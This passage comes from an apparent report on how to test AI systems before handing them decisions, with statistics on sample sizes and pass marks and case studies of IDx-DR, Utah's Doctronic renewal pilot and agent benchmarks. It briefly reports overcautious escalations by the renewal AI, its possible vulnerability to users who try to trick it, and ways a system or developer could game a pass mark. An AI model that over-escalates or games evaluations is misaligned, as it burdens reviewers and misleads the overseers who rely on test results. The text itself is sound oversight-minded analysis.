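The developer must not see the test cases beforehand. Avrin applies this rule even to systems that do not learn, because developers can adjust a design to suit a test they know about. He also recommends a dry run to find faults in the test. The dry run should use separate cases so that the developer does not see the real ones.

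### Obtaining reference answers

The most convincing reference answer is a recorded fact, such as a courier's proof that a parcel was lost. For many decisions, that fact comes late or never. A lender, for example, does not find out whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid. Most tests therefore rely on experts, who should judge each case without seeing the system's answer.

Comparing several experts' decisions with the reference answers shows how reliable those answers are. In *InsClaimBench*, four claims experts matched the reference decision on whether to pay 96.8% of the time. If the remaining mismatches came from faulty reference answers, a perfect system would also have scored about 97%, so the test could not have shown that any system met a 99% pass mark.

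It helps if the experts have better information than the system. In an earlier laboratory study, an almost identical version of IDx-DR found 97% of cases when experts judged the same photographs as the software. In the trial, where the experts had wider, three-dimensional photographs, the software found 87%. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the fall partly to the experts' better photographs, and partly to less experienced camera operators and a less selective choice of patients.

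An organisation's past decisions are easy to use as reference answers, but they contain past mistakes. When Wang marked the smaller scheduling model against the original agent's recorded decisions, the model's rate of wrongful approvals looked much like the original's. The increase in wrongful approvals appeared only when the model was marked against the scheduler's judgements. Because those came from one person, some of the increase could reflect that scheduler's preferences.

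### Setting the pass mark

The pass mark should be based on the comparator's performance and the severity assigned to each type of error. The simplest pass mark requires the system's errors to do no more total harm than those of the people it would replace. Separate limits on each type of error are easier to explain and prevent a system from offsetting dangerous mistakes by avoiding trivial ones.

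Averages can also hide weak spots. In *InsClaimBench*, the model Kimi K2.6 was right about whether to pay in 86.8% of car insurance claims but only 69.9% of medical claims. An insurer that handles both should set a separate passing score for each, or leave medical claims out of the delegated task.

The written pass mark should state how to count cases the system does not answer. It should also state how much statistical certainty a pass requires, which determines how many cases the test needs. Someone should sign and date it before the first result comes in.

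### The IDx-DR trial

The trial of IDx-DR is still a good model for this kind of test. Between January and July 2017, ten American primary care practices enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy. The practices' own staff took the eye photographs, with no previous experience and only four hours of training, so the trial tested the whole service as ordinary clinic staff would run it.

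IDx, the developer, funded the trial and helped write it up. To protect the result, an outside company locked the software before the trial and kept IDx away from the system and the data until the end.

Certified photographers then took reference images of each patient. Three readers at a specialist centre in Wisconsin graded the images by majority vote without knowing what the software had found. Midway through, the investigators began to seek out patients with high blood sugar because the trial needed more people with the disease. The statistical plan included a correction for the effect of this change on healthy patients' results.

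Complete results were available for 819 people. The software detected 173 of the 198 who had more than mild retinopathy and cleared 556 of the 621 who did not. After statistical adjustment, its sensitivity (the share of patients with the disease whom it detected) was 87.2%, with a 95% confidence interval of 81.8% to 91.2%. Its specificity (the share of patients without the disease whom it cleared) was 90.7%, with an interval of 88.3% to 92.7%.

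These estimates exceeded the preset endpoints of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity, as Abràmoff and colleagues write, but the formal test used lower thresholds of 75% and 77.5%. The software passed on both. Since the interval for sensitivity extends down to 81.8%, the trial did not establish that the true figure is above 85%. The formal minimum was also, oddly, lower for sensitivity than for specificity, even though Abràmoff and colleagues call sensitivity the criterion for patient safety.

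The trial handled missing cases better. Forty people had no complete reference grading. If the software had been wrong about all of them, its sensitivity would have fallen to 80.7%, still above the formal minimum. Another 33 people, ten of whom had the disease, got no result because their photographs were too poor. The trial reported this separately, as a 96.1% success rate in producing a result.

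That rate was lower at a German diabetes hospital. In *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues (2026) tested 875 inpatients, and the software produced a diagnosis for 63.4% of them. Staff could not get a photograph for 10.5%, and the software could not analyse the images of another 26.1%. The hospital used no drops to widen patients' pupils and allowed no retakes after submission, whereas almost a quarter of the trial's participants had needed drops. The operator also mattered, as one nurse failed to get images from 15.8% of patients and another from 3.3%. Some patients were children or had already had treatment for retinopathy, so they fell outside the software's intended use in the United States. The German result doesn't contradict the trial, but a clinic that plans to work without drops should not rely on the trial's 96.1%.

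### Language models and patient messages

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) applied a similar test to language models in *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population*. They checked whether 13 AI tools could pick out the 165 messages that described a hazard, such as a possible overdose, among 2,000 real texts from patients to their care teams. The patients were on Medicaid, the American public insurance for people with low incomes. The models read one message at a time and could not ask questions, so they were simpler than most agents.

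The study's main strengths are its cases and reference answers. Three doctors judged each message without seeing the AI's answers or, at first, one another's. The researchers also tested the tools on 41 scenarios that doctors had written, and the results were very different from those on the messages.

| Model | Hazards found, scripted | Hazards found, real | Safe messages cleared, real | Accuracy, real |
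|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 85% | 32% | 86% | 82% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81% | 30% | 87% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30% | 2% | 99% | 91% |

When GPT-5.5 was given similar, already labelled messages to consult, its score rose to 100% on the scripted hazards but fell to 26% on the real ones. Tuning the system on the scripted cases would therefore have made it worse on the real ones.

The researchers also froze the tools' settings before the test, as they should. But they removed messages that were only about appointments, bills or prescription refills. In live use, a person or program would have to filter those out first and could discard a hazard by mistake. They also didn't add extra examples of rare emergencies, so the 165 hazards are too few to show how the tools handle problems such as complications of pregnancy.

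Basu and colleagues set the pass mark in advance at 80% for both sensitivity and specificity, based on the IDx-DR trial. No tool or combination of tools reached it. A mark from eye screening is questionable here, because a later examination may catch a missed case of retinopathy, while a missed overdose may be fatal within hours. But the best balanced combination had only 68.5% sensitivity and 57.5% specificity, so a somewhat different mark would not have changed the result. Newer models might do better.

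Medical assistants or care coordinators usually read such messages first, and the study did not measure how many hazards they miss. The results therefore show that the tools failed a reasonable standard, but not that they are worse than the current service.

Weighting errors by their consequences changes the assessment most. Gemini was the most accurate of the three models, but it found only 3 of the 165 hazards. A tool that never raised an alarm would have been slightly more accurate, at 92%.

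Basu and colleagues recommend two workflows in which clinicians review the messages that the tools flag. They do not weight the errors, but one of their tools had been trained with a penalty 25 times as large for a missed hazard as for a false alarm. If a missed hazard counts as 25 penalty points and a false alarm as 1, the workflows incur about 959 and 926 points per 1,000 messages. Having clinicians read every message would incur about 918, assuming that they catch every hazard they see, so neither workflow improves on full review at that ratio. The workflows do better only if a missed hazard counts as less than about 22 or 23 false alarms.

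## How many test cases a competence claim needs

A pass mark applies to all the cases the system will decide, but a test covers only some of them. A system that falls short of the mark overall can still reach it by luck in a small test. How much of a result could be due to luck depends mainly on the number of test cases.

### A test without failures

Suppose the refund model decides 250 valid claims and wrongly refuses none. Its true failure rate may still be above zero. If the rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of no failures in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)^*n*. A model that wrongly refuses 1% of valid claims has an 8% chance of making no errors in 250 cases, so this result hardly rules out a 1% failure rate. For a model that wrongly refuses 2%, the chance is only 0.6%.

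Statisticians usually rule out any rate that would produce so good a result less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that survives is the 95% upper limit. To find it, set (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 and solve for *p*:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For more than a few dozen cases, this is very close to 3/*n*, which is easier to remember.

| Cases, all decided correctly | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
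|---|---|
| 59 | 5% |
| 149 | 2% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

The retailer's pass mark allows two wrong refusals in every hundred valid claims, so the retailer needs at least 149 valid claims with no wrong refusals. If a fifth of all claims are invalid, it has to draw about 186 claims to get 149 valid ones.

The figures of 250 and 1,250 come from Utah's prescription pilot. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's agreement with Doctronic requires physicians to review every renewal decision before it takes effect for the first 250 patients, and after it takes effect for the next 1,000. Assuming one decision per patient, if the physicians found no errors among the first 250, the true error rate could still be as high as 1.2%, or about 120 wrong decisions in every 10,000. If they found none among all 1,250, the upper limit would fall to about 24 in every 10,000.

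The 95% means that a system whose failure rate is exactly at the limit will still pass the test one time in 20. The method assumes that the cases are a random sample of the work and that the organisation fixed their number in advance. A retailer that keeps testing until it gets 149 cases in a row without a failure will eventually succeed with almost any model.

### When the system makes some mistakes

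Requiring a perfect result keeps the test small, but it also fails many good systems. Suppose the refund model's true rate of wrong refusals is 1%, half of what the pass mark allows. It would have only a 22% chance of deciding 149 valid claims without a mistake. The retailer can allow some mistakes without lowering its standard if it tests more claims.

| Wrong refusals allowed | Valid claims needed to show a rate below 2% | Chance that a model with a true rate of 1% passes |
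|---|---|---|
| 0 | 149 | 22% |
| 5 | 523 | 58% |
| 10 | 845 | 77% |

In every row, a model with a true rate of 2% has at most a 5% chance of passing. The larger tests keep that limit but pass good models much more often. A retailer that can test only 149 claims should expect to reject a model it would have wanted, unless that model's true rate is far below 2%.

When a test has produced some failures, a confidence interval gives the range of true failure rates that fit the result. Doctronic's proposal to Utah cites a study of 500 urgent-care visits in which its system's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 496 (99.2%). The 95% confidence interval for the rate of disagreement runs from about 0.2% to 2.0%. Even with 500 cases, the top of that range is about nine times the bottom, because there were only four disagreements.

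Agreement with the clinician is also different from accuracy. The system's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of the same visits, and where the diagnoses differed, expert reviewers preferred the system's performance in 36.1% of cases. The clinician was therefore wrong in some of the disagreements, and both may have been wrong in some of the visits where they agreed.

Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* repeats the 99.2% figure, but that figure is for urgent care, which is a different task from renewing prescriptions. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that in the first five months of renewals, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the rest. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the other 9%.

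That 9% is far outside the range of 0.2% to 2.0%. The statistics are still sound, because a confidence interval accounts only for chance in which cases were sampled, not for a change of task. The precision of the 91% depends on how many renewals it summarises. With 100 renewals, the interval would run from 84% to 96%, and with 1,000, from 89% to 93%. Whenever a supplier quotes a percentage, an organisation should ask how many cases it is based on.

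### Small groups within a large test

A result for the whole workload can provide almost no evidence about one part of it. Utah's agreement lists 192 drugs that Doctronic's system may renew. If the first 250 patients each renewed one prescription, the physicians would see an average of 1.3 cases per drug. One correct decision about a drug is compatible with a failure rate of up to 95%, two with up to 78%, and ten with up to 26%. In practice, common drugs would make up most of the 250 cases, and many others would not appear.

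This matters because the drugs carry very different risks. The list includes vitamin E and sodium fluoride, but also the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, for which a missed interaction can cause serious bleeding. A sample of 250 patients with no errors could include only two or three on blood thinners, and the physicians would have learned very little about how the system handles those drugs.

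Becker's describes a different plan, in which physicians review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medication, but the signed agreement says only "the first 250 patients". The agreement lists nine classes, so Becker's version would require 2,250 reviews instead of 250, and a clean result would put an upper limit of 1.2% on the failure rate in each class. The per-class plan is a much better test, although it could still hide differences within a class, such as those between aspirin and the other four drugs in the anticoagulant and antiplatelet class.

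Testing every drug to the same standard would take 192 × 250 = 48,000 cases, too many for a pilot. It is more practical to group drugs by how a renewal could go wrong, for example those that need a recent blood test, those with dangerous interactions and those with neither. The organisation then draws enough cases from each group and leaves out any group for which it cannot get enough.

An organisation should choose which groups of cases to delegate before it sees the test results. Suppose a system's failure rate is exactly at the limit in each of 20 groups, so that each has a 5% chance of passing by luck. The chance that at least one group passes is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. An organisation that searches the results for groups to delegate will therefore probably find one, even though the system is no better in that group than in the others.

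### Cases that fail together

All of these calculations treat each case as a separate piece of evidence, but cases are often related. For example, dozens of the home-care scheduling agent's wrong rejections had a single cause. The same happens with successes, since a model that handles one standard customer email correctly will probably handle fifty copies of it correctly.

Statisticians adjust for this by calculating an effective number of cases. If the cases come in groups of *m*, and *ρ* is the correlation between results within a group, then

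effective number = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

Suppose a test contains 1,250 renewals, five from each of 250 patients, and the correlation is 0.5. The effective number is 1,250 / 3, or about 417. If all the decisions are correct, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 0.7%, three times the 0.24% calculated from the raw count. The effective number would range from 250 with a correlation of 1 to 1,250 with a correlation of 0.

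The organisation can estimate the correlation from earlier results if those results include enough failures. Otherwise, the cautious choice is to count each patient, customer or template once. Utah's agreement partly does this by counting patients rather than prescriptions. But results for 250 patients are still correlated if they all use the same pharmacy software, because an error in reading its labels would affect them all. Testing across several weeks, sites and suppliers does more to expose such errors than adding cases from the same place.

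### Showing that a system is no worse than its comparator

Organisations often want to show that a system is at least as good as the people it would replace. A common mistake is to run a small test, find no statistically significant difference, and conclude that the two are equal. Suppose staff get 2 of 50 claims wrong and the model gets 5 of another 50 wrong. The difference is not significant, but the test is too small to rule out that the model's failure rate is roughly 14 percentage points higher than the staff's.

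A non-inferiority test deals with this by requiring positive evidence. Before the test, the organisation chooses a margin, the largest increase in the failure rate it would accept. It then calculates the 95% upper confidence limit on the system's failure rate minus the comparator's, and passes the system only if that limit is below the margin.

For example, suppose the retailer sets a margin of 2 percentage points, and staff and the model both decide the same 1,000 claims. Staff get 50 wrong and the model gets 54 wrong. Both are wrong on 20 of these claims, so the model alone is wrong on 34 and the staff alone are wrong on 30. The model's failure rate is 0.4 points higher. The standard error of that difference (its typical error from chance) is √(34 + 30) / 1,000, or 0.8 points, because only the claims on which one was right and the other wrong affect the comparison. The upper limit is

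0.4 + 1.645 × 0.8 ≈ 1.7 points

The model passes. It would have failed if staff and the model had each decided a different set of 1,000 claims with the same numbers of errors, because the limit would have been just over 2 points. When both decide the same claims, neither can get a harder set by chance.

Choosing the margin matters more than the arithmetic. On 10,000 claims a month, a 2-point margin allows up to 200 more wrong decisions, and the retailer should be willing to defend that number to its customers. If the model is as good as the staff, halving the margin requires about four times as many test cases. Performance can also decline gradually when each new system is compared with the last one. Three successive replacements, each within a 2-point margin, could raise the failure rate almost 6 points above that of the staff. Comparing every new system with the original staff result prevents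 this.

### Getting the same case right every time

A system can decide the same case differently on different attempts, as the scheduling agent did. Suppose a system is right 90% of the time on a case, and its attempts are independent. The chance that it is right eight times in a row is 0.9^8, or 43%.

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced a measure of this called pass^k, the probability that an agent completes a task correctly on all *k* of *k* attempts, averaged over tasks. It is much stricter than the similarly named pass@k, which needs only one success in *k* attempts. The benchmark simulates conversations in which the agent has to handle a customer's request by following a company's rules and updating the company's database. At the time, leading agents such as GPT-4o completed fewer than half of the tasks, and their pass^8 on the retail tasks was below 25%.

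Two systems with the same average accuracy can differ greatly on this measure. Suppose system A is right 90% of the time on every case, while system B is always right on nine cases out of ten and always wrong on the tenth. A's pass^8 is 43% and B's is 90%. Running A three times and taking the majority answer would raise its accuracy to 97%, but B would repeat its mistakes. B improves only if the organisation can recognise the difficult cases and escalate them.

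When the system decides each case only once, the pass mark should still be based on the ordinary failure rate. When people can try again, the chance of at least one failure across their attempts also matters. If the refund model wrongly grants a certain invalid claim 10% of the time, a customer who submits it eight times has a 57% chance of getting the money.

Agents have improved more in accuracy than in consistency. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on customer-service tasks from τ-bench and on GAIA, a set of 165 research and file-handling tasks. Each task was run five times and given a consistency score of (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeeded. Five successes or five failures score 1, four successes score 0.36, and three score 0.04. All the models scored low,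 and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

Rabanser and colleagues also combined consistency, robustness to changed conditions and the accuracy of the agent's stated confidence into an overall reliability score. Over the two years, this score improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. The agents coped well when a software tool failed, but many did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions without changing their meaning. A test should therefore include different phrasings of the same customer request. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common rule violations in the customer-service tasks, although the newest models broke the rules much less often.

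Agents may fail less often than they did in 2024 despite these results. An agent that always fails gets a perfect consistency score, and the overall score partly depends on things a retailer may not care about, such as whether an agent takes its steps in the same order. The customer-service sample is also small, because earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks and Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. An agent that got all 26 right could still have a failure rate of up to 11%, and running each task five times is not equivalent to testing 130 different tasks. Removing the faulty tasks also raised the measured accuracy substantially. Adding more cases would not have corrected that error if the answer key was still wrong about half the time.

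### Success at 50% and at 80%

The success rate behind a headline figure also matters. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, measures a model's ability by its 50% time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person would need to do the task. The 50% horizon is useful for tracking progress between models, but hardly anyone would delegate a decision to a system that fails half the time. The 80% horizon is closer to what a delegator needs, and it is always shorter.

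How much shorter the horizon is at higher success rates depends on how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose the odds of success halve each time task length doubles, and a model has a 50% horizon of four hours. The odds are 1 to 1 at four hours, 2 to 1 at two hours and 4 to 1 at one hour, so the 80% horizon is one hour. A 98% success rate means odds of 49 to 1, which the model would reach only on tasks of about five minutes. Real models will not follow this curve exactly, and the estimate is least trustworthy at high success rates, where there are few failures to fit the curve to. But a model with a four-hour 50% horizon may still be reliable only on very short tasks.

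### Failures too rare to test for

Some serious failures are so rare that no practical test can rule them out. The best-known calculation on this problem is by Kalra and Paddock in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. They asked how far driverless cars would have to drive to show they were as safe as human drivers. In 2013, American roads had 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles driven.

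| Miles needed to show, with 95% confidence, that | Deaths | Injuries | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| the rate is no higher than for human drivers, if the cars have no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| the rate is within 20% of the estimate | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| the rate is 20% lower than for human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The first row uses the same formula as a clean test of refund claims, but counts miles instead of claims. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles, and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. The last row is for cars that really are 20% safer, with an 80% chance of the test showing it. If they are only 5% safer, the distance needed to show a lower death rate rises to 215 billion miles.

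At the time, Google's self-driving cars had had 11 crashes in 1.3 million miles, four of them serious enough to require an official report. Four crashes over that distance are consistent with a true rate of about 80 to 790 reportable crashes per 100 million miles, a range that includes the human rate of 190. The cars had caused no deaths, but that record is also consistent with a death rate about 200 times that of human drivers.

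Kalra and Paddock mention that a non-inferiority test would need fewer miles. By their formula, if the cars are 20% safer than people and the public accepts up to 20% worse, the distance needed to test the death rate falls from 11 billion miles to about 2.8 billion, which is still far too many to drive before release.

Some of these comparisons take far fewer miles than others. A fleet that has driven 200 million miles can test whether its injury rate is 20% lower than that of human drivers. But even with no deaths, it could not yet show that its death rate is as low as theirs. Kalra and Paddock's rates cover every kind of road and vehicle, including motorcycles, whose riders die at about 20 times the overall rate. A fleet that drives only in good weather on city streets should instead be compared with people driving in the same conditions. Human driving also changes over time. The American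 death rate was 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 and later fell.

One objection to the calculation is that it considers only the miles driven. A researcher in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, argues that nobody would build such a car without taking many precautions first, so the useful question is how much the driving adds to the confidence people already have. This approach is more realistic, but the researcher admits that the result then depends heavily on that earlier confidence.

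Suppose a renewal system's rate of dangerous errors is either 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100, and it decides 250 test cases without making one. Someone who was 90% sure of the lower rate becomes 99% sure, and someone who was 50% sure becomes 92% sure. But 250 cases cannot distinguish a rate of 1 in 10,000 from 1 in 100,000, because an error-free result is very likely at either rate. If the organisation needs a rate of 1 in 100,000, almost all its confidence that the system meets it has to come from something other than the test.

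Kalra and Paddock recommend adding simulations, tests of chosen dangerous situations and pilot studies, together with rules that regulators revise as evidence arrives, but they expect uncertainty to remain. For an office decision, developers can also make the worst errors impossible. Showing that a renewal system wrongly approves an addictive drug less than once in 100,000 cases would take about 300,000 cases without such an error, or two and a half years at 10,000 a month. Utah's agreement excludes controlled substances, and a programmer can check in an afternoon that the software blocks every drug not on the permitted list.

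## Granting authority in stages

Even a good test leaves some doubt about how a system will perform once its decisions take effect. An organisation can limit the harm from misplaced confidence by handing over authority gradually. At first, people check decisions before they take effect. As good results accumulate, people check decisions afterwards instead, and then check fewer of them.

### How the stages work

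At the start, a person reviews every decision before it takes effect, so the system is only giving advice, and its mistakes do no harm if the reviewer catches them. Once the results are good enough, decisions take effect immediately and a person reviews each one afterwards. At this point the organisation has delegated the decision. Reviewers can still find every error, but now they have to repair its effects. A retailer can easily pay a customer whose claim its model wrongly refused, whereas a doctor who spots a bad prescription renewal three days later may be too late. In the last stage, people review only a sample, so most errors go unnoticed and the organisation has to estimate how many there are.

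If staff review decisions after they take effect instead of before, customers no longer wait for the review, but staff save no time because they still read every case. They save time only when they start reviewing a sample. An organisation that wants that saving will be tempted to rush through the middle stage, even though it is the only one in which people check every decision that has taken effect.

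The organisation should write the rule for changing stages before it begins, just as it fixes a pass mark before a test. The refund model might move up once staff have reviewed 523 valid claims and found no more than five wrong refusals, which is enough to show a wrong-refusal rate below 2%. Staff might go back to reviewing its decisions beforehand if they later find 12 or more wrong refusals among 500 valid claims. A model with a true rate of 1% would reach that limit in only about one in 200 such batches, while a model whose rate had risen to 4% would reach it in 98% of them. The retailer might withdraw the delegation altogether if the model starts deciding claims that mention an injury, which lie outside its scope.

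Twelve wrong refusals in 500 justify a step back, even though they don't prove that the true rate is above 2%. An unnecessary step back takes only some staff time, while waiting for proof leaves more customers with wrong refusals.

### Utah's agreement with Doctronic

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, the state's licensing division and Doctronic finished signing their agreement on 24 October 2025. The agreement ran for 12 months from that date, although the system went live only in December or January (reports differ). Doctronic proposed the agreement's safety protocol, which the state adopted as Schedule B.

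A patient who wants a renewal proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The system checks the prescription against Surescripts, a network that holds records of the medicines pharmacies have dispensed. It then asks the patient about topics including side effects, other medicines and recent laboratory tests, and applies clinical guidelines. It can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but only a limited number of times before the patient must see a clinician. Cases that fall outside the guidelines go to a doctor, and patients and pharmacists can also ask for one.

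Part 3C of Schedule B divides the pilot into three phases. In the first, physicians review every renewal decision before the renewal, for the first 250 patients overall. In the second, they review every decision afterwards, for the next 1,000 patients. In the third, they review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

Part 3C calls for "benchmarks" for how many requests the AI approves, how often physicians agree with it and how often prescriptions reach the pharmacy, but it sets no numerical pass mark for any of them. As written, the pilot moves to its second phase at patient 251 whatever the physicians found in the first 250. The agreement also sets no deadline for reviews in the second phase, so a physician could comply by reading a decision after the patient had finished the pills.

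The agreement is clearer about how to end the pilot. Either the office or Doctronic may terminate it at any time, for any reason. The pilot also ends if Doctronic fails to meet its obligations and cannot offer an adequate plan to correct the failure. No clause provides for returning to an earlier phase, although the office's director can amend the protocol in writing.

Every month, Doctronic must report how many requests its system accepted and denied, how many of each a physician reviewed, and how often the physician agreed. It must also report complaints and any known harm from renewals. These reports should let the state follow the system's performance, but the system may change. Schedule B promises regular updates and "feedback loops" that use clinical outcomes to train the AI, and nothing in part 3C restarts the count of patients after an update. Physicians could therefore review 250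 patients' renewals from one version, and a different version could enter the second phase. Michelle Mello of Stanford has warned of a similar problem, "scope creep". According to TechTarget, she fears that vendors may change a tool significantly after its adoption without facing the same scrutiny again.

### The medical board's objection

On 20 April 2026, eleven of the fourteen members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board called for immediate suspension of the pilot. They argued that a renewal is a medical decision, because someone has to check the dose, look for side effects and new interactions, and ask whether the drug still works. Patients who keep refilling without that assessment may spend months or years on an outdated treatment. The board also wanted people with medical training to review such pilots before they start.

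The state refused the next day. The main reason given in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) is that a physician was still reviewing every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. The response also says that several medical professionals had vetted the plan, and it invites the board to examine the pilot's data. Unlike part 3C, it requires consistent safety in the first phase before the second can start, but it gives no figure for this either.

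The state's answer is a good one for the first phase, when the AI only advises. But the board objected to renewals without a clinician's assessment, which would begin in the second phase. Physician review in April is little evidence of whether those later renewals would be safe.

In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) addressed a related criticism, that the system works without the patient's full medical record. A Surescripts record lists the prescriptions a patient has filled, but it does not reliably include blood test results, a recent pregnancy or a doctor's decision last month to stop the drug. The office replied that many ordinary renewals are made with no more information than this. Doctors covering for colleagues approve requests from a queue with limited individual review, telehealth companies renew prescriptions for patients they have never treated before,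 and Utah pharmacists may dispense an emergency refill without the prescriber's authorisation.

The board compares the AI with a doctor who reassesses the patient at every renewal, while the office compares it with the service that many patients actually get. If the office is right about ordinary practice, its comparison is more relevant to what the pilot would replace. But the office concedes that precise national data on how closely doctors review renewals are limited. The benchmarks in part 3C will not fill that gap, because they measure agreement with the AI, not how often ordinary renewals go wrong. The office also concedes that a full record matters most in long-term illness, which is what the pilot treats.

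It considered requiring the full record for renewal but decided against it, partly because about 22% of adults in Utah, by one estimate, have no primary care provider and may have no record to share. It recommended instead that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or accept a free telehealth appointment, and that Doctronic write down the reason when a patient declines.

Part of the office's reasoning is weak. The office argued that a full record would add little because the drug list already leaves out medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring. But in the same memo, it asked for blood tests for chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug, and for three drugs that prevent clots, all of which were still on the list.

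The office proposed tighter rules for these drugs. Before renewing any of the three clot-preventing drugs, the system would have to ask about bleeding, interacting medicines and recent or planned procedures, and escalate if the patient answered yes to any question. A physician would also have to see the patient after about 90 days. The system could no longer renew short courses of steroids on its own, and flecainide and similar drugs for irregular heartbeats would come off the list.

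By July, several drugs, including one for irregular heartbeats, had come off the list after safety complaints, according to The Insider's *В штате США Юта ИИ будет выписывать рецепты без надзора человека*, a Russian summary of Associated Press reporting. The state had removed some riskier drugs before launch. Shortening the list is another way to move down a stage, since it withdraws authority over the most dangerous cases while the rest of the pilot continues.

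In the May memo, the office also proposed deleting the liability waiver and lifting the liability cap in Doctronic's terms of service for claims that arise from renewals. The terms stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped each claim at $200 or six months' fees, whichever was greater. Becker's Hospital Review had reported in January that Doctronic carried malpractice insurance holding the AI to a physician's standard of accountability.

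### The results so far

Both of Doctronic's founders helped write the urgent-care study behind its 99.2% figure. The pilot produced the first evidence about renewals. About three months in, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated its system's disagreements with clinicians on a published scale of medical risk, and rated none worse than "minor-to-moderate". Outside testers found that the system might be vulnerable to users who deliberately try to trick it. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

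In the five-month results, physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. TechTarget reports that they also agreed with 69% of the escalations and considered the rest overcautious. Combining these figures with the system's 72% renewal rate gives the outcome for every 100 requests.

| Per 100 requests | Physician agreed | Physician disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal | 65.5 | 6.5 |
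| AI escalated | 19.3 | 8.7 |

The 6.5% of renewals for which the physician wanted more information matter most for the later phases. Many of them may have been harmless, but in the third phase they would have gone straight to the pharmacy. With 1,000 requests a month, there would be about 65 such cases, and a 5% to 10% sample would include between three and seven of them.

According to Origo, physicians were still approving every renewal in October, so the AI had apparently not yet renewed a prescription on its own authority. The pilot was therefore still in a phase meant for 250 patients after at least nine months. Either few patients had used it, or the state had kept full review longer than part 3C requires.

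The original term ended on 24 October 2026. Doctronic could request one extension of up to 12 months, and the state had to decide on the request before the term ended. Neither seems to have announced an extension.

### A pilot with a pass mark

On 5 October, Utah announced three more clinical pilots. One lets the company August AI renew prescriptions, another lets Expect Fitness draw up exercise plans for pelvic floor disorders, and the third, with Nolla Health, covers prescriptions for mild to moderate acne. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes Nolla's terms, which include the numbers that Doctronic's terms lack.

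| | Doctronic | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|
| Review before effect | Every decision for 250 patients | Every prescription, by two physicians |
| Review afterwards | Every decision for the next 1,000 patients | Every case |
| Sampling | 5–10% of renewals a month | At least 10% of cases |
| Condition for moving up | None stated beyond the number of patients | At least 95% agreement with physicians and no missed "hard stops" |

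A hard stop is a case that the AI must immediately escalate because the patient does not qualify for the drug. Nolla's rule therefore sets a separate, stricter limit on the most dangerous error, so good results on easy cases cannot make up for that error. Doctronic's 91% would fall short of the 95% mark if every request for more information counted as a disagreement.

Requiring no missed hard stops is a weak test if few patients have one. If only 20 such patients appeared in a phase and the AI caught them all, its true miss rate could still be as high as 14%. Nolla could test this better by adding artificial cases with hard stops.

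### Escalation and the share of cases decided

A system can improve its success rate by deciding fewer cases, as the seven-disease diagnostic agent showed. Suppose a renewal system receives 1,000 requests and its operator can choose how confident the system must be before it decides a request.

| | Cautious setting | Bold setting |
|---|---|---|
| Requests decided | 400 | 900 |
| Wrong decisions | 4 | 36 |
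| Failure rate | 1% | 4% |
| Share of cases decided | 40% | 90% |

A supplier could truthfully advertise a 1% failure rate or a 90% share of cases decided, but no setting here achieves both. The supplier should therefore report both figures for each setting.

The organisation should choose between the settings by looking at the 500 requests that only the bold setting decides. The system gets 32 of those wrong, or 6.4%, well above its average of 4%. If doctors would get 3% of the same requests wrong, they would make 15 errors, so the cautious setting would prevent 17 errors but require 500 more reviews. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how serious the errors are.

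A pass mark that ignores the share of cases the system decides rewards a developer for escalating more. Based on the five-month figures, Doctronic's system could raise physicians' agreement from 91% to 95% by escalating about three more of every 100 requests, if it picked the ones that physicians would have questioned. That would be an improvement, and it would add little work for physicians. But if the system could not tell which requests those were, it would have to escalate many more to reach the mark, and physicians would again do much of the work.

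Part 3C rightly calls for both the approval rate and the agreement rate, but the approval rate counts only "eligible" requests. If the system cannot read a patient's label or match the name on it, it turns the patient away with an email address for technical support. Unless the operator reports these patients separately, they can be missing from both rates, much like people whose eye photographs were too poor for IDx-DR to analyse.

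A system can also escalate too often. Physicians thought almost nine of every 100 requests had come to them unnecessarily. The state called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system and said it was not rushing to reduce it. That seems sensible while physicians review everything anyway, because an unnecessary escalation adds little work.

### Licensing the provider or authorising the function

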